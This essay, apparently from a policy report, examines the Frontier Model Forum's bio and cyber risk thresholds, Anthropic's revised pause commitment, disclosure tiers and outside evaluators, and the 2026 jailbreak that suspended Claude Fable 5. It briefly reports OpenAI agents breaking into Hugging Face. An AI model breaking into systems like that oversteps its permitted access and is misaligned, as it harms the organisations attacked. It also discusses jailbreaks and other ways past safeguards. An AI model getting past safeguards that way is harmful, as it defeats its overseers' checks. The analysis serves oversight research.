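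A capability threshold avoids most of these estimates, since the company only has to find out whether the model can do the task. This is the main reason developers prefer it. The Forum acknowledges that such a threshold can miss the context in which people use a model. It does not discuss another drawback, which is that a company choosing a capability as its limit implicitly decides how much risk is acceptable below that limit without having to write the amount down.

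The Forum describes two other kinds of threshold. A *compute threshold*, like those in EU and state law, is easy to measure. But smaller models can be dangerous and larger ones harmless, so the Forum considers it at best a first filter. An *outcome-based threshold*, which Meta uses, is based on how much the model would help someone carry out a given threat scenario.

In June 2025 the Forum combined these ideas into a two-step scheme in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. A model crosses an *enabling capability threshold* when it has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. The developer then adds safeguards and applies an *acceptable training or deployment threshold* to decide whether it can release the model or train it further. This lets the developer commit to expensive protections in advance but delay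 them until a model needs them.

The second step again raises the question of acceptable risk, which the members answer vaguely. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" them, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. The Forum quotes these tests without proposing a figure or a common standard of proof.

The Forum is more specific about which harms belong in a framework. The harm must be severe, large in scale, and potentially sudden or irreversible. There must also be a credible path to it, and the model must make it more likely than existing tools do. The Forum notes that developers have no shared numerical definition of severity. It cites Britain's National Risk Register, which counts more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage as catastrophic.

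By these criteria, the Forum finds an emerging consensus on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyber attacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour. In November 2024 it saw no broad consensus on risks beyond the first two. In June 2025 it said only that every member's framework covered at least two of the three.

### Biology: help for people without expertise

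The most detailed agreement concerns biological weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), all six members' frameworks contain some version of the same threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". It based the paper on discussions with experts from academia, industry and government.

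Members fully agree only on the threshold for this low-skilled attacker. Several also have a threshold for helping people with doctorates, perhaps in a small group or a moderately sized state programme, develop a new or especially dangerous weapon. The Forum mentions this as another threshold worth monitoring.

Crossing the non-expert threshold does not mean an attack is easy, because an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Forum therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards.

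The Forum lists five abilities that a developer should look for as evidence: reasoning like an expert about possible threats, helping to acquire materials and equipment, helping to design a weapon or fix a failing protocol, helping to release the weapon, and carrying out biological research independently. Each counts as evidence only if the model does significantly better than the baseline resources. The Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evaluation, since a single test will rarely settle the question, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough.

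The meaning of "significant" is equally unclear. Every member uses this word or a similar one, such as "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that companies must use their own judgement. Two companies could therefore get identical test results and disagree about whether their models had crossed the same threshold. The Forum suggested that it "may be useful" to agree on a meaning, and nine months later it made the same suggestion about cyber risks in nearly the same words.

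Anthropic (2026), a member of the Forum, reported that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the result was still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

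Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty by applying the safeguards anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This suggests a better rule than the one in the Forum's paper. Under this rule, a developer would treat a threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise, so weak evidence would lead to more caution. Some harmless models would get unnecessary safeguards, but that seems better than missing a dangerous one. Neither the biosafety paper nor the section on evidence in the later cyber paper adopts this rule.

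### Cyber: two thresholds and a weaker consensus

In its February 2026 report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum describes an emerging consensus on two thresholds. A model crosses the first, which is borrowed from biology, if it significantly helps people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated attacks. It crosses the second if it carries out a complete attack without human intervention. Such a model could attack many targets at once without rest, whereas skill and availability limit human attackers.

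The evidence again consists of five abilities: planning an attack, finding a zero-day exploit (a way to use a flaw that defenders do not yet know about), writing complex malware, gaining greater access inside a system, and attacking a well-defended target autonomously. The Forum repeats that developers should consider these abilities together and compare the model with existing resources.

One of the list's examples of attack planning, gathering publicly available information about cyber threats, is surprisingly weak. Microsoft, whose thresholds the Forum prints in the same report, puts almost exactly that ability in its "Low" risk category. The requirement that a model do the task significantly better than existing tools partly solves the problem, but a developer would still have trouble knowing how much weight to give a positive result.

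Members also agree less about novices than the Forum suggests. In its table of the six members' cyber thresholds, only Microsoft refers to low-skilled attackers. Amazon refers to a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI do not specify a skill level. Their thresholds could still cover help to novices but do not single it out, whereas all six biological thresholds do in some form. Automation has wider support, with Meta and OpenAI referring to end-to-end attacks and Amazon and Anthropic also mentioning automation.

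The Forum acknowledges several other gaps. Frameworks generally do not have thresholds for helping highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most damage, though Microsoft mentions them in its "Critical" level. The Forum leaves open whether to worry more about a little help for thousands of novices or a great deal of help for one attacker. Some members set thresholds by a model's ability to defeat "state of the art" security, but the Forum notes limited agreement on what that is. Cyber abilities are also harder to judge because defenders can use them to find and repair the same flaws that attackers exploit.

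The cyber report also had a narrower basis. The Forum attributes its findings to expert discussions among the member firms, whereas for biology it also mentions academics and officials. It is somewhat unclear which of the cyber report's sentences are recommendations. In the PDF, companies "should" set out the sequence of steps in an attack, while in the web version they "often" do. That difference could matter to a regulator looking for best practice.

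### Three members side by side

The table compares the main biological and cyber thresholds of three member companies and gives the date of each wording. The July 2026 entries come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the rest come from the Forum's two papers.

| Company | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons with catastrophic potential; or replaces the scarce experts needed for new weapons | July 2026: no cyber row in its table of thresholds. January 2026: significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
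| Google | May 2025: significantly assists a low-resourced actor with dual-use protocols, substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties | January 2026: gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI | May 2025, High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle without human intervention | January 2026, High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example through end-to-end automation. Critical: finds and builds serious zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack alone |

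The biological thresholds are similar. All three companies are concerned about people who could not make a weapon without help, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have a higher threshold for new weapons. But Google's threshold describes an attacker who lacks resources, not necessarily knowledge. A trained biologist with little money would count as low-resourced but not as a novice.

In cyber, the three differ more in what they measure. OpenAI describes specific technical achievements, so an evaluator would know roughly what to test. Google's threshold depends on expected harm, so applying it requires the kind of estimate that capability thresholds were supposed to avoid.

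The similarities between members' frameworks are hard to attribute to the Forum's papers. All six members had a non-expert threshold for biology before the Forum published its paper, which describes the agreement as already present in their frameworks. The working group's earlier discussions may have helped produce that agreement. Companies also had other reasons to converge, including the Seoul commitments and the example of the first frameworks. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own 2023 framework, before the Forum had published anything on the subject.

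Later changes also show little convergence. In 2025 Anthropic had the most testable biological threshold of the three. It compared what attackers could achieve with the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise. The July 2026 wording for known weapons omits the comparison year and the time limit. Anthropic also dropped its cyber threshold from the table less than five months after the Forum presented it as part of a consensus. It may still test for cyber risks without a threshold.

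The Forum's more likely contribution is a shared description of the problem. Its lists of evidence give companies a common starting point, and its tables show how the companies differ. For most of those differences, including the meaning of "significant" and the levels of attacker skill, the Forum has recorded each company's approach without recommending one.

### Risk compared with what?

All these thresholds concern added risk, so they raise the same question as the Forum's evaluation advice about which baseline to use. The Forum's June 2025 report describes two approaches. A *static* baseline stays fixed at a chosen date, such as 2023. A *marginal* assessment compares the new model with whatever is available when the company tests it, including other companies' models.

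Some Forum members compare a model with the tools available in a fixed past year, and others compare it with the tools available now. For biology, OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic used 2023 in its thresholds as of May 2025. Microsoft compares with currently available tools, including open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run). Meta asks whether a model makes possible a "net new" outcome that existing tools, including other frontier models, do not. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Meta's, even if both companies measured its abilities perfectly.

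The argument for marginal assessment is reasonable. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one will not prevent much harm. A company that never updated its baseline might restrict useful products and lose customers to its competitors. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a static baseline does not reflect those changes.

An example shows how quickly the total can rise if everyone reasons in this way. Suppose each release may add up to 10% to the risk that existed just before it, and six releases in a row add 8% each. The total risk is then

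1.08⁶ ≈ 1.59

times the original, an increase of about 59%, although no release has crossed the line. With a fixed baseline, the second release would have crossed it, because 1.08² is about 1.17. The releases need not come from one company. If each of the Forum's six members released one model, a single round would be enough.

The Forum calls this "risk creep" and acknowledges that a reckless developer can make it worse by raising the baseline for everyone else. It leaves the question open, saying that harmonised practices would help. It suggests that developers could keep their safety standards as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information to make this possible. That would stop a company from falling below its competitors, but it would not stop them all from becoming less strict together.

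Some members also let competitors' behaviour affect the second step, choosing safeguards, so safeguards can change even if the baseline for measuring capability stays fixed. As of June 2025, OpenAI could relax its requirements if another company had released a similar model without comparable protection. It had to confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic had a similar provision. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

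Reporting both measures would be better. The static measure would show how far the danger had risen since a given year, and the marginal one how much a particular release contributed. Anthropic's July 2026 policy partly does this. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from what others have released. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Outsiders could at least see that the total risk was rising, though the company could still proceed.

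### Who should set the line

The most obvious objection to these thresholds is that the companies bound by them also set them. A low threshold can delay a product or make it more expensive, and a company that sets a high one gets the revenue while other people bear much of the risk. Agreement among six companies does not remove this conflict of interest, because all six benefit from a threshold that rarely stops a release.

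Developers can reply that nobody else has the data yet, the insiders' advantage that Fagan described in 2023. They also know which safeguards are practical. A regulator that set a precise threshold without this information might choose one that was useless or impossible to measure. Anthropic's difficulties with its own biology tests make this a serious concern.

But the reply only justifies giving developers a large role in measurement. Data about a model can show how much it helps a novice, but not how much risk the public should accept in return for its benefits. Aircraft manufacturers know their products better than anyone, but regulators still set the acceptable probability of failure. A government can also require companies to share their data.

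The Frontier Model Forum largely accepts this distinction. It writes that the final decision about risks and benefits requires "inclusive public discourse", input from many stakeholders, and governance that represents collective priorities. Anthropic goes further and says it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and judge whether their arguments for safety are adequate. These are notable concessions from organisations with an interest in the current arrangement. However, neither the Forum's biosafety paper nor its cyber report proposes a way for the public to decide.

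*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives governments, academics and civil society a way to judge the thresholds that companies publish. Grading can expose a vague threshold and embarrass the company responsible, but the company still decides whether to change the threshold.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

The stability of a voluntary threshold depends on the promise attached to it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

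Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Some further commitments apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

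Anthropic's reasons were that the evidence about whether models had crossed its thresholds was ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly implement the highest safeguards alone. In the policy itself, it argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That could well be true, but Anthropic could have foreseen it in 2023, when it made the promise, and any developer can make the same argument at any time.

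Despite the change, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve the protections it had introduced in May 2025 against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It also added regular risk reports, with external review in some circumstances. The old commitment was not absolute, since by 2025 it already allowed Anthropic to reconsider its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

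Even so, the episode is strong evidence that these norms can change quickly. In November 2024 the Forum had said that every existing framework included a commitment to restrict development and deployment, which it called "a key requirement" of the Seoul commitments. Fifteen months later, Anthropic, the member that had published the first such framework, made its own commitment conditional. It had not yet faced the situation it feared, and wrote that no careful developer had yet had to pause while others moved ahead. It had introduced its existing safeguards at what it called reasonable cost, so it changed the commitment before anyone had tested it at a level where keeping it would have been a serious burden.

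## Who sees the results and who checks them

Anyone could compare Anthropic's old pause commitment with its new one because both were public, but test results are harder to check. A company may report that its model gives novices no significant help with biological weapons, but readers cannot dispute this unless they know who took part, what the participants had to do and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. In 2025 the Forum published a brief on how much of this developers should disclose and a report on how they can use outside assessors. When a company discloses less, readers have to rely more on outsiders who have seen the evidence.

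### The three reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, sorts 18 kinds of information by how widely a developer should share them. The tiers are meant to avoid two hazards. An *information hazard* is information that could itself help someone do harm, such as a working method for getting a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. An *attention hazard* arises when a report alerts people to a harmful possibility they might not have considered. Under the Forum's precautionary rule, developers should share something more widely only if they are highly confident that it will create neither hazard.

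Tier 1 is for the public. Reports at this tier should give the research question, the general field, the type of test, the background of any human participants, the model's name, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations, including any concerns about statistical power. A report on a benchmark should include one sample question, with dangerous details removed. If the benchmark is public, developers should publish their methods and results in full.

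Tier 2 is for "trusted networks", which can include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and important suppliers. They may see the full threat model, the detailed design of the test, the interpretation of the results and a general account of the developer's elicitation methods. Many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but the Forum did not find enough consensus to put them in Tier 1. It suggests developers might instead publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation.

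Tier 3 information stays with the developer and the few others who need it to make a decision, such as an evaluator or a national security agency. It covers specific weaknesses in a model, the training data that made it better at biology, and private test questions. The Forum would allow wider sharing of a weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

### One evaluation and three readers

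Imagine that a developer tests an unreleased model on 60 people with no laboratory training. Half use the model and half use ordinary web search, and each person has to plan and troubleshoot a procedure with a harmless virus. Six of the 30 people with web search succeed, compared with 12 of the 30 with the model. The developer also trains its test version further in biology, writes 200 private questions and discovers a prompt that gets past the safeguards. Under the Forum's tiers, this is roughly what each reader could learn:

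| | Member of the public | Trusted researcher | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A controlled trial in virology with novices | The detailed protocol and scoring, if the developer shares them | The same |
| Results | Success rates of 20% and 40%, and an overall risk level | What the result implies for a real attack | The same |
| Threat model | Only what the research question reveals | The full version, unless the threat is very severe | The full version, if the agency needs it |
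| Further training | Perhaps the hours spent | A general description | The same, and possibly details of the data |
| Prompt that defeats the safeguards | Nothing until the developer fixes the problem | That a weakness exists, without the model or method | The model and method, if needed for a decision |
| Private questions | One example, edited if necessary | Usually no more than the public | The full set, if needed for a decision |

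The public would learn that the success rate doubled, but perhaps not how reliable that finding is. The brief calls for the participants' backgrounds and performance, but does not explicitly call for their number. With 30 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −3 to 43 percentage points, so the trial is compatible with no effect. With 300 in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 13 to 27. Publishing the number of participants would not help an attacker.

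The researcher could find out whether the task resembled a real obstacle and whether the graders were too strict. However, the Forum says that the methods of uplift studies should stay within trusted networks or remain private, so a company could follow this advice and show them to no outside researcher. The Forum does not explain how a researcher comes to be trusted. It has its own channel for sharing information, but according to its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, it was still exploring how to extend that sharing beyond its six members to governments. A rival company would be more likely than a university virologist to hear about the weakness through this channel.

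The government agency could learn the most, but the brief gives it no right to anything. The developer decides when disclosure is "appropriate".

If more of the novices had succeeded and the model had crossed a threshold, the public might learn much less. The brief says that researchers may then keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general findings, such as the overall risk level. The Forum also mentions, without adopting it, some experts' argument that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to be able to examine such a claim. The argument is sensible, since a mistaken claim could put a dangerous model on the market.

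Basing the decision to name a tested model on its result can also tip off attackers. If companies leave the name out only after an alarming result, the omission hints that the result was alarming.

### The security argument

The case for secrecy is especially strong in biology. A developer can repair a safeguard after someone publishes a way around it, but nobody can withdraw a published account of the hardest step in an attack and how a model helps with it. One malicious reader may be enough to cause a disaster, while the few specialists who could use the details for good could receive them privately. An attacker can learn where to start even from a finding that contains no instructions, such as which model is best at troubleshooting failed virus experiments. Publishing the test questions can also ruin the test, because they may end up in the training data of later models.

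Sharing results privately has risks too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds dangerous results is an attractive target, and a small non-profit will probably find it harder to defend itself than a large technology company. For its own work, the Frontier Model Forum promises on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page that domain experts will review material for hazards before publication.

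These are good reasons to withhold protocols, detailed threat models and ways around safeguards, but not sample sizes, error estimates or the hours spent on elicitation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. Each report included some useful details that the other two did not. If one company can publish a detail safely, danger is probably not the main reason its competitors leave it out.

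The Forum's tiers also mix security with commercial interests. Detailed methods can go into Tier 2 because they are hazardous or proprietary, and "proprietary concerns" are among the reasons for keeping training data private. The brief does not call for companies to state which reason applies, so readers cannot tell whether a company left something out for security or commercial reasons.

An independent reviewer can solve part of this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know whether the missing material would have mattered. A biological report could include a similar statement with little added danger, provided that someone outside the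 company had seen the full version.

### What the Forum accepts as outside assessment

In *Third-Party Assessments*, published in August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum accepts three purposes for bringing in outsiders. They can confirm the developer's own work (*confirmation*), test its safety claims by different methods (*robustness*), or add expertise or staff that the developer lacks (*supplementation*).

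| Purpose | Kind of assessment | What the outsider does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Replication | Runs the developer's tests again | Needs a nearly identical model and full documentation |
| Confirmation | Methodology review | Checks whether the tests measure the danger they are meant to measure | Misses errors made while running them |
| Confirmation | Holistic review | Checks whether the evidence supports the decision | Relies on documents |
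| Robustness | Open-ended assessment | Applies its own methods | Few people have the necessary skills |
| Robustness | Adversarial testing | Tries to defeat the safeguards | Depends on the testers' skill |
| Supplementation | Specialist help | Helps design or run the developer's tests | Is not mainly a check on the developer's claims |

The imagined virus trial shows why confirmation is useful. Its confidence interval includes zero, so the developer might report that it found no statistically significant uplift and conclude that the model is safe. A methodology reviewer could point out that the trial was too small to support that conclusion. A holistic reviewer should also object, because the Forum's list of common reasoning errors includes treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

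The categories are clear and would help a company plan an assessment, but they are broad. A company that hired a virologist to write some of its test questions could truthfully say it had used third-party expertise, even if nobody had checked its conclusions. The Forum even allows internal staff to do an open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently independent of the teams running the main tests. Such staff can do valuable work, but their employer still has a financial interest in the result.

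The Forum treats outside assessment as optional. Its report covers how to implement such assessment "where appropriate" and describes it as a complement to internal work, not a replacement. The Forum calls it "particularly valuable" for models near a threshold or for new kinds of safeguards, but does not say that developers should use it even then. Developers choose the timing and depth. The Forum's reasons are that few organisations can do the work well, their methods differ, and no technical standards exist for it. In 2025 these were fair reasons not to demand a full outside assessment of every model, but weaker reasons not to recommend one for the few models near a threshold.

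The Forum says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and model weights. Confirmation may require the developer's documents and access to the model, while robustness testing usually needs more hands-on work. A version of the model with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". Assessors must follow confidentiality agreements and strict data-handling rules, and must prove they can protect sensitive material before they receive it.

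The report's advice on independence is mostly about judgement and method. It says assessors should be separate from the development process and able to challenge its assumptions, but it does not bar them from owning shares in the developer or doing other business with it. It also does not give them a right to publish. It mentions payment only as a subject for future work on "sustainable funding models". It does not say whether a developer may choose and pay its own assessor, which would give the assessor a reason to be lenient.

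Across the two papers, the Forum makes secrecy the default for hazardous details of biological tests but leaves outside review optional.

### What independent evaluators asked for

Outside researchers wanted considerably more. *Frontier AI auditing* pointed out that frontier AI gets less independent scrutiny than aviation, consumer products or finance. It called for deep access to non-public information, continuous monitoring, and graded assurance levels showing how much confidence an audit can support. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose any access limits and redactions. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of other evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with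 the companies they assess.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra helped write METR's report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that it is too early to focus on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. She wanted evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists could reach their own conclusions. This would also expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the companies. Cotra was writing about the risk of losing control of AI systems, where publishing evidence carries different hazards than it does in biology. But her point about evaluators applies to both, because readers who see an outside reviewer's verdict without the evidence have to trust the reviewer instead of the company.

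She accepted that full openness is impossible, and her own team did not publish its prompts or code. Outsiders could therefore dispute the team's interpretation but not repeat its analysis exactly. In biology, that is probably the most the public can expect. Researchers need the questions, the scoring rules and the same version of the model to repeat a test, but they can often dispute the result if they know the design, the sample size, the effort put into elicitation and the reasoning from the scores to the decision. Developers can usually publish those details without revealing anything dangerous. If a company doesn't publish them, outsiders can't disprove its claim to follow best practice.

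### The commitments of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, which is much more ambitious than the Forum's goal of providing the minimum necessary information. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly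 the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can challenge these publicly without revealing the withheld text.

Anthropic has three levels of terms for outside evaluators, and METR's are the most generous. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, is at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The outside reviewer for biology therefore has the weakest publication rights, although biology is the field on which the Forum has written its most detailed reporting advice. The hazards may justify redactions, but a company can protect sensitive details without controlling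 the whole publication, as METR's terms show. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

The financial arrangements vary too. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for its evaluation work, though companies have given it access to their models and free tokens to use them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for a separate evaluation, and the two already had a joint business group. This looks like the kind of commercial tie the open letter opposed.

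OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, which is still far more than outsiders normally see.

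The limits mainly concern access to staff and publication. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that let OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for choosing which staff Apollo may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other critics made the same complaint. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx also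 objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

Whether staff feel free to talk may matter as much as the written terms. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but the dispute could discourage other employees from speaking openly. METR's proposal for private interviews would only partly help.

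### Whether the Forum led or followed

Outside testing began well before the Forum's report. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The UK AI Safety Institute had already tested an Anthropic model before its release in June 2024. The Forum acknowledged that it was describing existing practice, calling the contents of its report "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards".

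Practice then went further than the report. In October 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report with access to the unredacted text, an internal critique and interviews with key employees. This was a holistic review in the Forum's sense. The Forum's paper, published less than three months earlier, may have encouraged it, but Anthropic had other reasons to try such a review, and METR's account of the evidence it used gives no sign of the Forum's influence. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, four of the Forum's six members let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence. These members could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

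Events did more than guidance to prompt the commitments of September 2026, which followed the summer's incidents, public warnings from researchers who had left Anthropic, and a debate about slowing AI development. In November, fifteen months after the Forum's report, OpenAI responded to its critics by telling NPR that there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it hoped to help establish best practices by sharing what it learned. OpenAI, a founder of the Forum, evidently did not think the report had settled the matter.

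The Forum promised a follow-up relating its categories to established testing and accreditation standards, but its website listed none by the end of July 2026. It could write something more useful by making the best terms its members have accepted a common minimum. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings, and OpenAI lets Apollo say when the company has refused to confirm something. The Forum could recommend that every member offer both terms to every outside assessor. This would still allow dangerous material to be redacted, and the Forum would for the first time be recommending more than some of its members already do.

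## The 2026 scale for rating cyber jailbreaks

In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models, went offline because of a dispute over a reported jailbreak, a reproducible way past its safeguards. Few people had seen the evidence. The US government thought the jailbreak was dangerous and Anthropic thought it was minor, but they had no agreed way to measure its severity. Developers' frameworks included cyber thresholds for deciding when a model needs safeguards, but those thresholds didn't measure how serious it is when someone gets past them. Five months later the Forum published a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks.

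### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cyber security. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, the Commerce Department and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reportedly tested Fable before release and did not tell Anthropic to hold it back.

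Researchers at Amazon, also a Forum member, soon found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the finding in a call with administration officials. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

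CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. It also reports that Anthropic spoke of a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had received only "verbal evidence", while the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic was addressing how much the jailbreak unlocked, and the administration was addressing whether to believe the person who reported it.

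Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's findings after two weeks of review with the government and Amazon. Several less capable models could identify the same software flaws as Fable had. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the result. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests.

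The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had first made several promises about security, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Neither explanation would help another developer judge how severe a jailbreak must be before the government suspends a model.

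### From Anthropic's draft to the Forum's scale

When Fable returned, Anthropic wrote that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. So developers had no shared way to decide which findings to fix first, and governments had no common standard for when to act.

Scoring systems did exist. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) described one that measures how much prohibited content a model produces, in areas such as illicit drugs and chemical and biological threats, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 10. But a model can produce a lot of prohibited text that anyone could find elsewhere, so a high score does not necessarily mean that an attacker has gained much.

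On 18 June, while Fable was still offline, Politico reported that the White House and Anthropic were working on a new measure. Newsquawk's *The White House and Anthropic are working on a framework*, which relays the report, says the measure would "guide potential government intervention". Transformer thought it unclear whether CAISI, the part of government that knows most about AI, was involved.

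On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a framework for rating jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers had made the finding that led to the suspension. Anthropic published an early draft within days, and *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) described it on 3 July.

The Forum released Version 1.0 of its own scale in November 2026, and Kumari reported the release on the 9th. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* calls it a preliminary framework and quotes representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Google DeepMind say they contributed, and Anthropic's representative thanks the security experts "across member companies who put this together". Meta is the only one of the six members not quoted,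 and the Forum does not say whether it took part.

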